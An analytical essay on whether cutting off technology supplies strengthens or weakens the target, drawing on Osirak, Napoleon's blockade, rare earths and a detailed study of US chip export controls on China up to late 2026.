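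The cutoff also reduced Moscow's influence over China and its knowledge of China's nuclear programme. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China no longer felt obliged to support Soviet proposals for test bans and arms reductions. The Soviet Union knew where every Chinese nuclear site was, since it had helped build them, and Beijing began to fear an attack. The Nuclear Museum describes a new weapons-design centre at Zitong that China built in secret, partly underground.

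### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft bombed and destroyed the larger of two French-supplied research reactors at Osirak, near Baghdad, before it had started up. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges the raid a success by Israel's stated reasons for attacking. It is disputed whether Iraq then got closer to a bomb than it would have with the reactor intact.

Iraq's Osiraq reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, collects estimates of how much it could have produced in a year. The CIA estimated 1 kilogram, the Iraqis 2, France 4 and Israel 8. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms, so Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to make enough for one, provided nobody noticed. French technicians worked at the site every day,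 and making that much plutonium would have taken some 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. Reiter thinks the French would have noticed and stopped supplying fuel.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors kept visiting the ruined reactor while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

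These figures measure Iraq's effort, and its results were much less impressive. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which is difficult. Centrifuges do this by spinning uranium gas to separate out the kind needed for a bomb. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand more. Jafar expected to have enough material for one bomb in 1993 or 1994, but the Gulf War stopped the programme in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's ablest defender, argues that it succeeded because it forced Iraq onto this slower path. Reiter replies that the reactor would not have given Iraq a bomb by 1991 either, because Iraqi scientists had not solved several problems of weapon design.

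Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on newer Iraqi sources and accepts part of each argument. She finds that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also made the technical work harder and slower. Ten years later, Iraq was still on the threshold of being able to build a weapon.

How much of the later effort the raid caused depends on whether she is right that there was no earlier weapons programme. Reiter reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but his source is the physicist Khidhir Hamza, whom several people with knowledge of the programme have accused of exaggerating or lying. If Saddam did give that order, the raid enlarged an existing effort and drove it underground. Iraq was also at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, which would have given it a reason to want nuclear weapons even if Israel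 had never attacked.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an International Security policy brief, that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country with only a few facilities may decide that rebuilding is too expensive or fail to find a willing supplier. A country that can already make its own nuclear fuel can rebuild quickly and now has a stronger reason to do so. For countries in between, either outcome is possible. This is plausible, but she counts only three such limited attacks: on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway in 1942–43, on Osirak, and on a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

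### Programmes that suppliers slowed or stopped

Iraq's experience before the 1981 raid is better evidence for denying technology to rivals. Iraq wanted a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France refused and sold it a much less useful model. The refusal limited Iraq's supply of plutonium more than most accounts of the bombing acknowledge, and it did not lead Saddam to expand the programme as he did after the raid. But other suppliers were less careful, and in the 1980s Iraq obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany and a specialised high-speed camera from Japan.

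South Korea gave way under heavy American pressure in the 1970s. It had planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, but cancelled the purchase in early 1976. South Korea relied on the United States for troops, loans and nuclear fuel, so it risked losing far more than it would gain from the plant. France also backed out of selling a similar plant to Pakistan in 1978, again after American pressure. But Pakistan already had centrifuge designs stolen from Europe, and it went on to build a bomb with enriched uranium.

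In "The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions" (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller finds that since the late 1970s, American sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way but have discouraged other countries from starting one. Countries that depend heavily on the United States expect to be punished, so they do not start. Those that start anyway are mostly isolated regimes with less to lose, so sanctions look useless if one counts only the countries that suffered them. The same bias affects any list of famous embargoes, since cases such as Osirak and the Sino-Soviet break are well known partly because the target persisted.

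### French cotton under Napoleon's blockade

Nuclear programmes are few and secret, so it is hard to say what any of them would have achieved if they had not been denied technology. The economist Réka Juhász found a better natural experiment in the wars of 1803–15, when Napoleon tried to close continental Europe to British goods. Britain had mechanised cotton spinning and France was far behind, with about 900 spinning jennies (an early spinning machine) in 1790 compared with Britain's 18,000. When the blockade began, machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as in London.

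British goods still got through the blockade, but those bound for northern France had to take long detours through Germany or southern Europe, while the routes to southern France hardly changed. Northern spinners therefore received much more protection from British competition, for reasons unrelated to how good they were. Juhász reconstructed the trade routes from shipping reports in *Lloyd's List* and counted spindles from French industrial surveys. She then compared the growth of spinning capacity in regions where the cost of trading with Britain had risen a lot with growth in regions where it had risen little.

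Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, finds that better-protected regions expanded mechanised spinning more, and that the advantage lasted long after the wars. The paper's 2015 version estimates that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of trade-cost increases added about as much capacity as the average region had at the end of the blockade. Each extra spindle a region had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Better-protected regions also had higher industrial output per person for several decades, though not in the late nineteenth century.

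This is strong evidence that a temporary loss of foreign supply can build a lasting industry. It is weaker evidence of how much the blockade enlarged French spinning overall, because Juhász compares regions with each other. Before the blockade, France's largest concentration of spindles was in the south, according to the American Economic Association (2017). Spinning later shrank in some southern regions, so part of the north's growth may have displaced spinning there. French cotton exports grew substantially after the wars, which suggests that the industry improved overall, but France also kept tariffs on British cotton goods.

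The effect also depended on who was cutting off whom. Napoleon kept British yarn out of France, which brought French spinners more customers. Meanwhile, Britain was trying to keep its technology from foreigners by banning the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers until 1843. Juhász regards that ban as one reason France had been so slow to mechanise. The French could get blueprints and hire a few English and Irish engineers, but they lacked the practical knowledge that comes from using the machines. Losing access to British yarn thus encouraged French producers, even as losing access to machines and experienced people held them back.

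### Rare earths, 2010 and 2025

China's restrictions on rare earth exports are a modern case. Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, lasers and other products, and in 2010 China mined more than 95 per cent of the world's supply. That July it cut its export quotas by about 40 per cent. In September, after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands, Japanese traders reported that shipments to Japan had stopped. By mid-2011, the prices of some rare earths had risen more than tenfold.

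Buyers responded quickly. Japan put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company, and the American firm Molycorp reopened a mine in California. Manufacturers also learned to use less rare earth material. Eugene Gholz argued in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014) that these ordinary market reactions had already removed much of China's leverage. By the mid-2020s China's share of world rare earth mining had fallen to about 70 per cent, and Japan had reduced its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90 per cent to about 60.

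In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025), Laura Alfaro and colleagues used patents, trade data and measures of how much each industry relies on rare earths to compare industries before and after China restricted the metals. Outside China, innovation and exports rose in the industries that used rare earths most. Much of the new technology used the metals more efficiently, so the restrictions helped some of the foreign manufacturers they might have been expected to hurt.

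But other producers replaced only part of the Chinese supply. Prices collapsed after 2011, China abolished its quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and Molycorp went bankrupt the same year. China kept about 90 per cent of the refining, which is harder to set up than a mine. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Importers had had fifteen years of warning, but Ford and Suzuki soon had to stop some production.

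The response in 2025 was more expensive. In July the US Defense Department agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which now owned the California mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years to keep it from failing as Molycorp had. Lynas had begun refining dysprosium, one of the restricted metals, in Malaysia that May. But new mines and refineries take years to build, so money committed to them does not immediately help factories that need magnets.

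China kept its leverage partly because it had relaxed the earlier restrictions, and cheap Chinese supplies returned before most of its competitors were viable. A supplier that alternates between restricting supply and selling at low prices can make its customers eager to find other sources while bankrupting the firms that would provide them.

### Leaving before the cutoff

Customers can also start to leave before a supplier has cut anyone off. Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger model this in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). In their model, a powerful country demands concessions from others and threatens to end trade or financial services if they refuse. A target gives in if the concession hurts it less than losing the relationship would. The most the powerful country can demand is therefore the difference between what the target gains from the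 relationship and what it could gain from its next best option.

Suppose a country earns 100 by using a foreign supplier and could earn 70 without it. The supplier can extract concessions worth up to 30. If the country spends 5 on developing an alternative that would earn it 90, the supplier can extract only 10. Let *q* be the probability that the supplier will extract as much as it can. The country expects to lose 30*q* if it does nothing and 5 + 10*q* if it invests, so it should invest if *q* is above 25 per cent. A government that thought coercion unlikely would not invest, but one public threat, even against another country, could change its mind.

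The investment is worthwhile only if it produces a decent alternative. If spending 5 raised the fallback from 70 to just 72, the country would be better off staying dependent, even if it were certain to be coerced.

Clayton and colleagues add that power grows disproportionately as a country approaches control of the whole supply. A small alternative source can therefore greatly weaken a near-monopolist, which helps explain why Japan thought Lynas worth supporting. They also find that countries acting separately tend to go too far in building their own alternatives. Many industries become cheaper or more useful as more countries share them, so each country that builds its own version makes the shared one less attractive to the rest. This leaves the world more fragmented and poorer than if the countries had coordinated. The powerful country might prevent this by promising not to abuse its position,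 but such a promise faces the commitment problem.

### When substitution works

The model takes the quality of the alternative as given, but in practice that quality depends heavily on the market, what the target already knows and how much time it has.

A large home market gives new producers enough customers to survive while their products are still poor. French spinners could sell to domestic customers whom British yarn could no longer easily reach. Iraq's programme had a single customer, the state, which would pay almost anything but could not give the engineers practice in making thousands of machines for sale.

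Substitution is also much easier if somebody has already shown how to make the good. In 1914 the British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, which it needed for explosives and fertiliser. The German firm BASF had opened the first commercial plant for making ammonia from air only the year before, and Germany expanded the process fast enough to keep fighting. But a state must also be able to build the equipment. Japan knew how to make oil from coal but could not build and run enough plants in time. Spinning machines were cheap and France could copy them, whereas a uranium enrichment plant needs materials and precision parts that few countries make.

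New producers usually start out worse and need time to catch up. French yarn was at least twice as expensive as British yarn when the blockade began. If French costs had fallen by 10 per cent a year relative to British ones, the gap would have closed in between six and seven years (2 × 0.9^*t* = 1 gives *t* = 6.6). At 5 per cent a year it would have taken more than thirteen, longer than the wars lasted. If British spinners had improved just as fast as the French, the gap would never have closed.

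## US chip controls on China and the two readings of their effect

The United States limits sales to China of finished AI accelerators, which leaves more customers for Chinese producers, and also of the tools and components those producers need. French spinners similarly gained when British yarn stopped reaching France, but the loss of British machines held them back. People who judge the US controls mainly by the accelerators tend to think the United States has built up its rival's industry, while those who focus on the tools tend to think it has slowed that industry down.

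### From supercomputers to Huawei

In February 2015 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports to four Chinese supercomputer centres, because it believed their machines were doing calculations for nuclear explosives. It then refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. In 2016 China unveiled a faster one, Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors. Its designers had been developing that line of processors for years, so the refusal did not start the project, though it may have made it more urgent.

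In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm, from American chips, but later relented. In May 2019 it put the much larger Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that cannot buy controlled American goods without a licence. The original stated aim was to punish Huawei for selling technology to Iran in breach of sanctions and for obstructing the investigation. Officials also worried about its 5G network equipment. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes the consequences in *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023).

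The listing did not cover most chips made outside the United States, so Intel and Qualcomm could still sell Huawei many of theirs. Huawei used American software to design replacements for other chips and had them made abroad in factories that relied on American equipment. In May 2020 the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, complained of Huawei's "indigenization effort", which he said was "still dependent on U.S. technologies". The listing had prompted this substitution within a year, and his department responded by widening the control. It extended the ban to foreign-made chips that Huawei had designed, if the factory used American technology, and in August to any chip made with such technology.

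Huawei used the months between the two extensions to build a huge stockpile, but the ban still hurt the company, whose revenue fell by 28.5 per cent between 2020 and 2021. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, but in early 2023 it hoped to sell only 30 million that year.

Washington also tried to limit what Chinese factories could make. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the licence that ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors. The United States added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, but ruled out only equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometres and below. Little equipment fits that description, because chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90 per cent of their tools from one node to the next. In about six months the Commerce Department approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers.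 Allen concludes that the listing definitively blocked almost nothing except EUV, and that SMIC could legally buy everything it needed to make 7-nanometre chips.

### The rules of 2022 to 2024

The rules of October 2022 applied to all of China. They required licences for powerful AI accelerators, for the equipment used to make advanced chips and for parts that Chinese toolmakers might build into their own machines. They also stopped Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* (2025) quotes the stated purpose, which was to limit China's ability to make chips for uses "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". According to Allen, the administration hoped to push Chinese manufacturing back to where it had been before it reached 14 nanometres. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* records that Gina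 Raimondo, the commerce secretary, expected to have achieved much of her "grand vision" in "five or six years", which would mean 2027 or 2028.

Japan and the Netherlands joined the US controls in 2023. Japan's controls took effect in July and covered 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch controls took effect in September and extended the existing limits on EUV lithography to some of ASML's best older machines. Neither country named China as its target. The delay before the controls took effect allowed Chinese chipmakers to stock up on Dutch and Japanese equipment.

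The 2022 US rules restricted accelerators that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with each other, so Nvidia, the leading American designer, sold China versions with slower links. In October 2023 the United States closed this gap by dropping the test of link speed. In December 2024 it extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and 140 more companies. Its stated aim was to limit China's capacity to make advanced chips for military use.

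The rules measure an accelerator by its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The chips Nvidia could sell in China have varied widely on this measure.

| Period | Best Nvidia accelerator on sale to China | Total processing performance |
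|---|---|---|
| Until autumn 2022 | A100 | 5,000 |
| 2023, until October | H800, with slowed links | 15,800 |
| 2024 to April 2025, and again from August 2025 | H20 | 2,400 |
| From January 2026, case by case | H200 | 15,800 |

The H200 is as powerful by this measure as the H800 that Washington banned in 2023, and it has more memory and full-speed links.

### Reopening, and closing again

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, citing the risk that it would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July it reversed the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted to the American technology stack". He was trying to keep Chinese customers from turning to Chinese suppliers, the danger that critics of the controls describe. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about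 the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200. The rule that followed in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. Exporters must certify that the sales will not delay American orders, that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to American users, and that the buyer will keep out unauthorised users. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. The stated aim is to maintain American "technological superiority" by keeping China's computing power from exceeding America's. Because the chips pass through the United States, the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff on them.

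Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing held back most of the imports. By November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

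A new American rule took effect two days later. Chinese companies had been renting accelerators in foreign data centres, which the limits on shipping chips to China did not cover. The Commerce Department's BIS (2026), which administers the controls, said the rule was meant to stop anyone getting round the existing restrictions this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H200s, a small fraction of what a leading developer uses to train a model. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia,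 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts many American-owned companies.

Congress may impose stricter controls. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Negotiators have also been considering the Chip Security Act. The committee version quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) would require, within a year of enactment, that exported chips carry a mechanism for checking whether they have been diverted. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December.

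Beijing has looked for substitutes and has also retaliated. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American firm Micron, and in July it required licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It also objects to most new controls. The day after Washington released the remote-access rule, China's commerce ministry said it disrupted global supply chains.

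### The argument that the controls gave Chinese suppliers their market

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026), by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, argues that the controls may be creating the demand for Chinese-made chips that decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. Beijing had long been able to pay for factories, but it struggled to find them customers. Chinese companies preferred foreign chips because they usually worked better, and domestic suppliers with few customers had little chance to improve. After 2022, Chinese companies had to consider that Washington might cut off their foreign supply. Buying worse chips at home became insurance against that risk, and the orders gave domestic suppliers revenue and experience with demanding users.

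American controls have helped Chinese suppliers gain customers in two ways. When Washington blocks a sale, the Chinese firm loses its best competitor, and fear of a future ban may be enough to make buyers switch even while the foreign product is still available. That fear would explain why Shivakumar and colleagues find the clearest move to domestic suppliers in older types of chip, most of which the United States still allows China to buy. They also cite government orders to buy Chinese and better Chinese products, either of which could have caused some of the switch without American controls.

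They accept that the controls hurt China at first, by slowing the deployment of large AI models and keeping most chip production from advancing beyond 7 nanometres. But they expect any American advantage to be short-lived. They suggest that the officials who designed the controls foresaw a Chinese response but may have underestimated how fast and intense it would be.

All three work on CSIS's programme for American innovation, and Howell is a trade lawyer who specialises in semiconductors. Their 2025 paper called the controls "at best a short-term palliative" and asked for more public money for American chip research. A finding that controls backfire supports that request, but this does not make the finding wrong. The extra funding would make sense even if the controls had slowed China considerably.

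Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, had a much more direct interest. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese competitors more determination and government support. A month earlier, Nvidia had lost permission to sell the H20, which cost it about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and related commitments. In April 2026 he said that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). His account is self-interested but useful, because Nvidia knew a great deal about why its Chinese customers were leaving. But he tended to treat Nvidia's loss of sales to Huawei and growth in China's computing power as the same problem, when the lost sales hurt Nvidia whether or not China ends up with more computing power.

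The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank funded partly by technology companies, makes a similar case. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) supports keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese military but calls the loss of the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

In June 2026 Xu Zhijun, Huawei's chairman, said that the restrictions on his company had unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry, as reported in *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China's massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026). Huawei has gained customers because Nvidia is absent, and Xu knows better than most outsiders what Huawei's engineers had to do. But he also has reason to exaggerate, because Beijing wants to hear that self-reliance is working, and Americans may lift the controls if they become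 convinced that they are useless. Huawei may want both protection from Nvidia and access to TSMC's factories, so it could benefit from some controls while wanting others lifted. That could explain why Xu would say the controls backfired, even if complaining about them would help keep the ones that benefit Huawei in place.

### The argument that the controls deny China the means to succeed quickly

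In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024), Allen begins his case for the controls by pointing out that China had made it official policy to replace foreign chips and chipmaking equipment years before Washington cut off ZTE. He argues that if Beijing was going to try anyway, the important question is how much foreign help it would have had.

Toolmakers' engineers help customers plan the factory, install the equipment and solve problems when too many chips come out defective. Before October 2022, some foreign suppliers also did research on advanced manufacturing for Chinese customers, according to Allen's industry sources. Chinese toolmakers could buy foreign components and hire American experts. The 2022 rules cut off much of this, so a Chinese company might have had more money and more willing customers but fewer ways to learn.

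Allen also compares chips with industries that the United States did not restrict. China came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them. In electric cars, Tesla trained a network of Chinese suppliers that now also serves its competitors. Within semiconductors, he cites an analysis by Bernstein Research to argue that technical difficulty predicts Chinese progress better than American controls do. These comparisons show that selling freely to China does not guarantee that it will stay dependent. They are weaker evidence that controls work, because solar cells are much easier to make than advanced chips and China might have mastered them quickly under an embargo too.

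In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), the historian Chris Miller considers what would have happened without the Dutch refusal. SMIC would have received an EUV machine in 2019 and probably many more afterwards. The Chinese government would have invested more, and SMIC would have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after Taiwan's TSMC. Western competitors would have expected lower profits and invested less. CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, would have found it easier to produce high-bandwidth memory. Miller writes that China was in fact still a marginal producer of AI chips in 2025 and relied on smuggling and on chips that a shell company had obtained illegally from TSMC.

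SMIC's failure to get any EUV machines is well documented, but the rest of this path is much less certain. Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines and have had great trouble matching TSMC. SMIC might have had the same trouble with them, although it would have had more government support and a large home market. Miller's counterfactual also mostly concerns a 2019 decision. Even if it is entirely right about EUV, it doesn't settle whether the later ban on selling accelerators did more good than harm.

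Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, puts more weight on China's competitors. He argues that Huawei's output of computing power is falling further behind Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips improve faster and TSMC can make far more of them. Chinese production could therefore grow every year while the gap widens. McGuire helped to shape the policy and has a reputation to protect, but other people can check the quantities he compares.

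Lennart Heim, an AI hardware specialist then at the RAND research institute, argued early in 2025 that the controls could still be effective even though the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones. He said that limits on hardware take years to affect models because companies train on chips they already own. DeepSeek had obtained many of its chips before the rules tightened in October 2023. Heim expected a chip shortage to limit first how many users a company could serve and how many experiments it could run. Miller agrees that the controls had not seriously slowed Chinese models by mid-2025, and suggests that they may have made it harder to offer those models to many people.

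Such a delay is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to test. A good Chinese model in 2024 does not refute it, and neither does one in 2025 if companies still have old or smuggled chips. The old stock will eventually become too small to matter, so anyone who predicts a delayed effect should say roughly when it will appear.

### Effects that differ by product and period

Allen writes that the controls have "both helped and hindered Chinese firms", in different ways and at different times. The 2018 action against ZTE made a great impression on Chinese leaders and companies. Yangtze Memory, a leading maker of storage chips, started removing American suppliers in 2019, before any significant control applied to it. But Allen insists that a stronger desire for domestic equipment is not the same as faster progress in making it.

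He offers an explanation based on the order of events, which he calls plausible but not proven. The controls of 2018 to 2020 frightened China into trying harder but left Chinese toolmakers free to buy foreign parts and advice. By 2022 China's government and companies were already trying about as hard as they usefully could, so the new rules added little motivation and took away much of the foreign help. If he is right, the early controls did more to speed up China's toolmakers, and the later ones did more to slow them down. Imposing all the restrictions at once, together with the Dutch and Japanese, might have provoked China just as much but given it less time to prepare.

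The effects may also vary by product. Chinese factories can make older chips, such as those in washing machines, with equipment they can still buy, so fear of a cutoff may quickly increase domestic sales. Advanced accelerators require fine lithography and high-bandwidth memory, which customer demand alone cannot supply. Chipmaking equipment varies too, with etching tools easier to replace than EUV machines.

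Comments in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times support both readings. In Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says a long halt in H200 sales could speed up the move to domestic chips for running existing models. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, says the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time" and names advanced lithography as a remaining bottleneck. Xiang's admission is the more informative of the two because a state newspaper has less reason to print it.

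Beijing's treatment of the H200 complicates both main arguments. If American bans had created the protected market, permission to sell the H200 should have ended much of the protection. Instead, the Chinese government kept most of the chips out itself. Shivakumar and colleagues could reply that years of American controls had persuaded Beijing to accept short-term shortages for the sake of independence. Allen could reply that Beijing had wanted independence all along. Either way, Beijing shielded its chipmakers from the kind of competition that bankrupted rare earth producers when cheap Chinese supplies returned after 2011. Lutnick's plan to keep Chinese developers dependent needed Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing did not want them to remain dependent.

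### What each argument predicts

The two sides often use different measures of success. China's AI capacity depends on domestic accelerators, foreign ones that reach China legally or illegally, and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The figures below are invented, use units of compute, and exclude rented accelerators.

| Case | Domestic chips | Foreign chips | Total | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
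| No controls | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |
| Controls hasten domestic production | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| Controls slow domestic production | 15 | 40 | 55 | 27% |

The domestic share rises in both cases with controls, even when domestic production falls, because foreign chips have disappeared. A higher domestic share alone therefore doesn't show which reading is right. In the middle row, China makes three times as many chips as it would without the controls but has half as much compute. That would be a failure to someone worried about Huawei but a success to someone worried about Chinese AI models.

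If the controls provoked China, its push for self-reliance should have grown after them by more than earlier plans and normal growth can explain. The increase should be largest in products that Washington restricted or seemed likely to restrict, and buyers who had resisted government pressure for years should have switched suppliers without new orders from Beijing. If China was already committed to self-reliance, spending and purchasing should follow its pre-2018 plans, with similar growth in fields the controls did not cover. Allen's timing explanation predicts a jump in effort after 2018 and a smaller one after 2022.

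Predictions about output are harder to check, because both sides expect China to make more and better chips than it used to. Shivakumar and colleagues expect this to happen sooner than it would have if China had free access to foreign products, and they expect Chinese engineers to find methods that do not depend on Western tools. Allen and Miller expect Chinese factories to come later, cost more and be smaller than they would have without the controls, especially where production depends on EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory. If the effects differ by product, the controls should have sped up China's progress in older chips and simpler tools and slowed it in advanced accelerators.

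If the controls provoked a Chinese buildup, China should be short of AI capacity at first, and the shortage should ease as domestic accelerators replace foreign ones. Washington would then have less to threaten China with than before. McGuire and Heim expect the shortage to last or grow, because American companies keep adding newer chips while Chinese factories try to catch up with older ones. They would expect it to limit the number of users Chinese companies can serve and the size of their largest training runs before it affects test scores, because borrowed methods and efficient engineering can make up for some missing hardware on tests. The remote-access rule should make this easier to judge, since rented foreign chips have so far hidden part of any shortage at home.

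## Whether the controls made China try harder

China had been paying companies to replace foreign chips for more than a decade when Washington barred US companies from supplying ZTE in 2018, so the controls can explain only effort beyond what it was already making. Budgets, research and purchases of Chinese products measure that effort, not how good the chips were.

### The plans Beijing already had

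In 2006 the Chinese government adopted a science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and started state-funded "mega projects" to pursue it. It created a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014. A year later it announced Made in China 2025, a ten-year programme that also covered electric cars and other advanced industries. Chinese factories were supposed to supply 70 per cent of the chips the country used by the end of 2025, but according to Shivakumar and colleagues at CSIS, they supplied about 30 per cent.

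The planners also set targets for chipmaking equipment. Allen's 2024 paper for CSIS lists several from a technical roadmap of September 2015. Chinese firms were to supply half the equipment for 90 to 32 nanometre chips by 2020 and 30 per cent of the equipment for 20 to 14 nanometre chips by 2025. They were also to build an immersion lithography machine, the most advanced kind after EUV, by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030.

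These deadlines matter when a later achievement looks like a reaction to the controls. Shivakumar and colleagues mention reports that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen has built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. China had set that goal four years before the Dutch government withheld SMIC's machine, though the refusal may well have brought the project more money and better people. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, reports a broader finding that Chinese companies benefited from the restrictions. Attributing a chokepoint's removal to the controls would require knowing whether it was already on the 2015 list and how fast China was removing chokepoints that Washington had not targeted.

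China's targets are only weak evidence of what it would have done without the controls. If Chinese companies had continued to prefer foreign chips and tools, China might have spent heavily and kept missing its targets.

Made in China 2025, the industrial plan launched in 2015, may also have helped bring on the controls. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Kwang and Lee, 2026) describes American trade restrictions as a way to counter the plan. Huawei's listing had other causes. But if Kwang and Lee are even partly right, Beijing helped create its own window of vulnerability by announcing its goal of self-sufficiency long before it could do without foreign suppliers.

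### Public money and research

The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in a second round in 2019 and 344 billion in a third in 2024. The second round followed the actions against ZTE and Huawei and the third followed the 2022 rules, so the timing of both fits a response. China's economy also roughly doubled between the first round and the third. Relative to the economy, the 2019 round was no larger than the first, and the 2024 round was perhaps a fifth larger.

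Besides the fund, local governments give chip companies land, tax breaks and grants. After the ZTE affair, Beijing told these governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the industry. Shivakumar and colleagues put total public funding at $150 billion since 2014, but that total combines the years before and after the controls, so it cannot show whether spending jumped once they began. Some large grants came before the broadest restrictions. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to the whole country.

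Companies' behaviour is better evidence of alarm. In May 2018 Pony Ma, the chairman of the internet company Tencent, said the ZTE case had made clear that China could not compete without its own chips and operating systems, however advanced its mobile payments were. When Yangtze Memory began removing American suppliers in 2019, it and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to the work full time. A company merely following the 2015 roadmap would have had little reason to do this so suddenly.

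Research spending shows no such break. Allen added up the research budgets of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers and found that they grew very fast from 2015 onwards, both before and after the United States began restricting chips. Growth slowed somewhat after 2021. That fits his suggestion that the effort had nearly peaked by 2022, but he also suggests that Chinese chipmakers, who were hurrying to buy foreign machines before new controls arrived, may have had less to spend on domestic ones for a while.

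Effort can also grow while the growth rate falls. A budget that rises from 10 to 15 grows by 50 per cent, and one that rises from 30 to 42 grows by 40 per cent, although the second increase is more than twice as large. Allen notes that growth in absolute terms remained very high.

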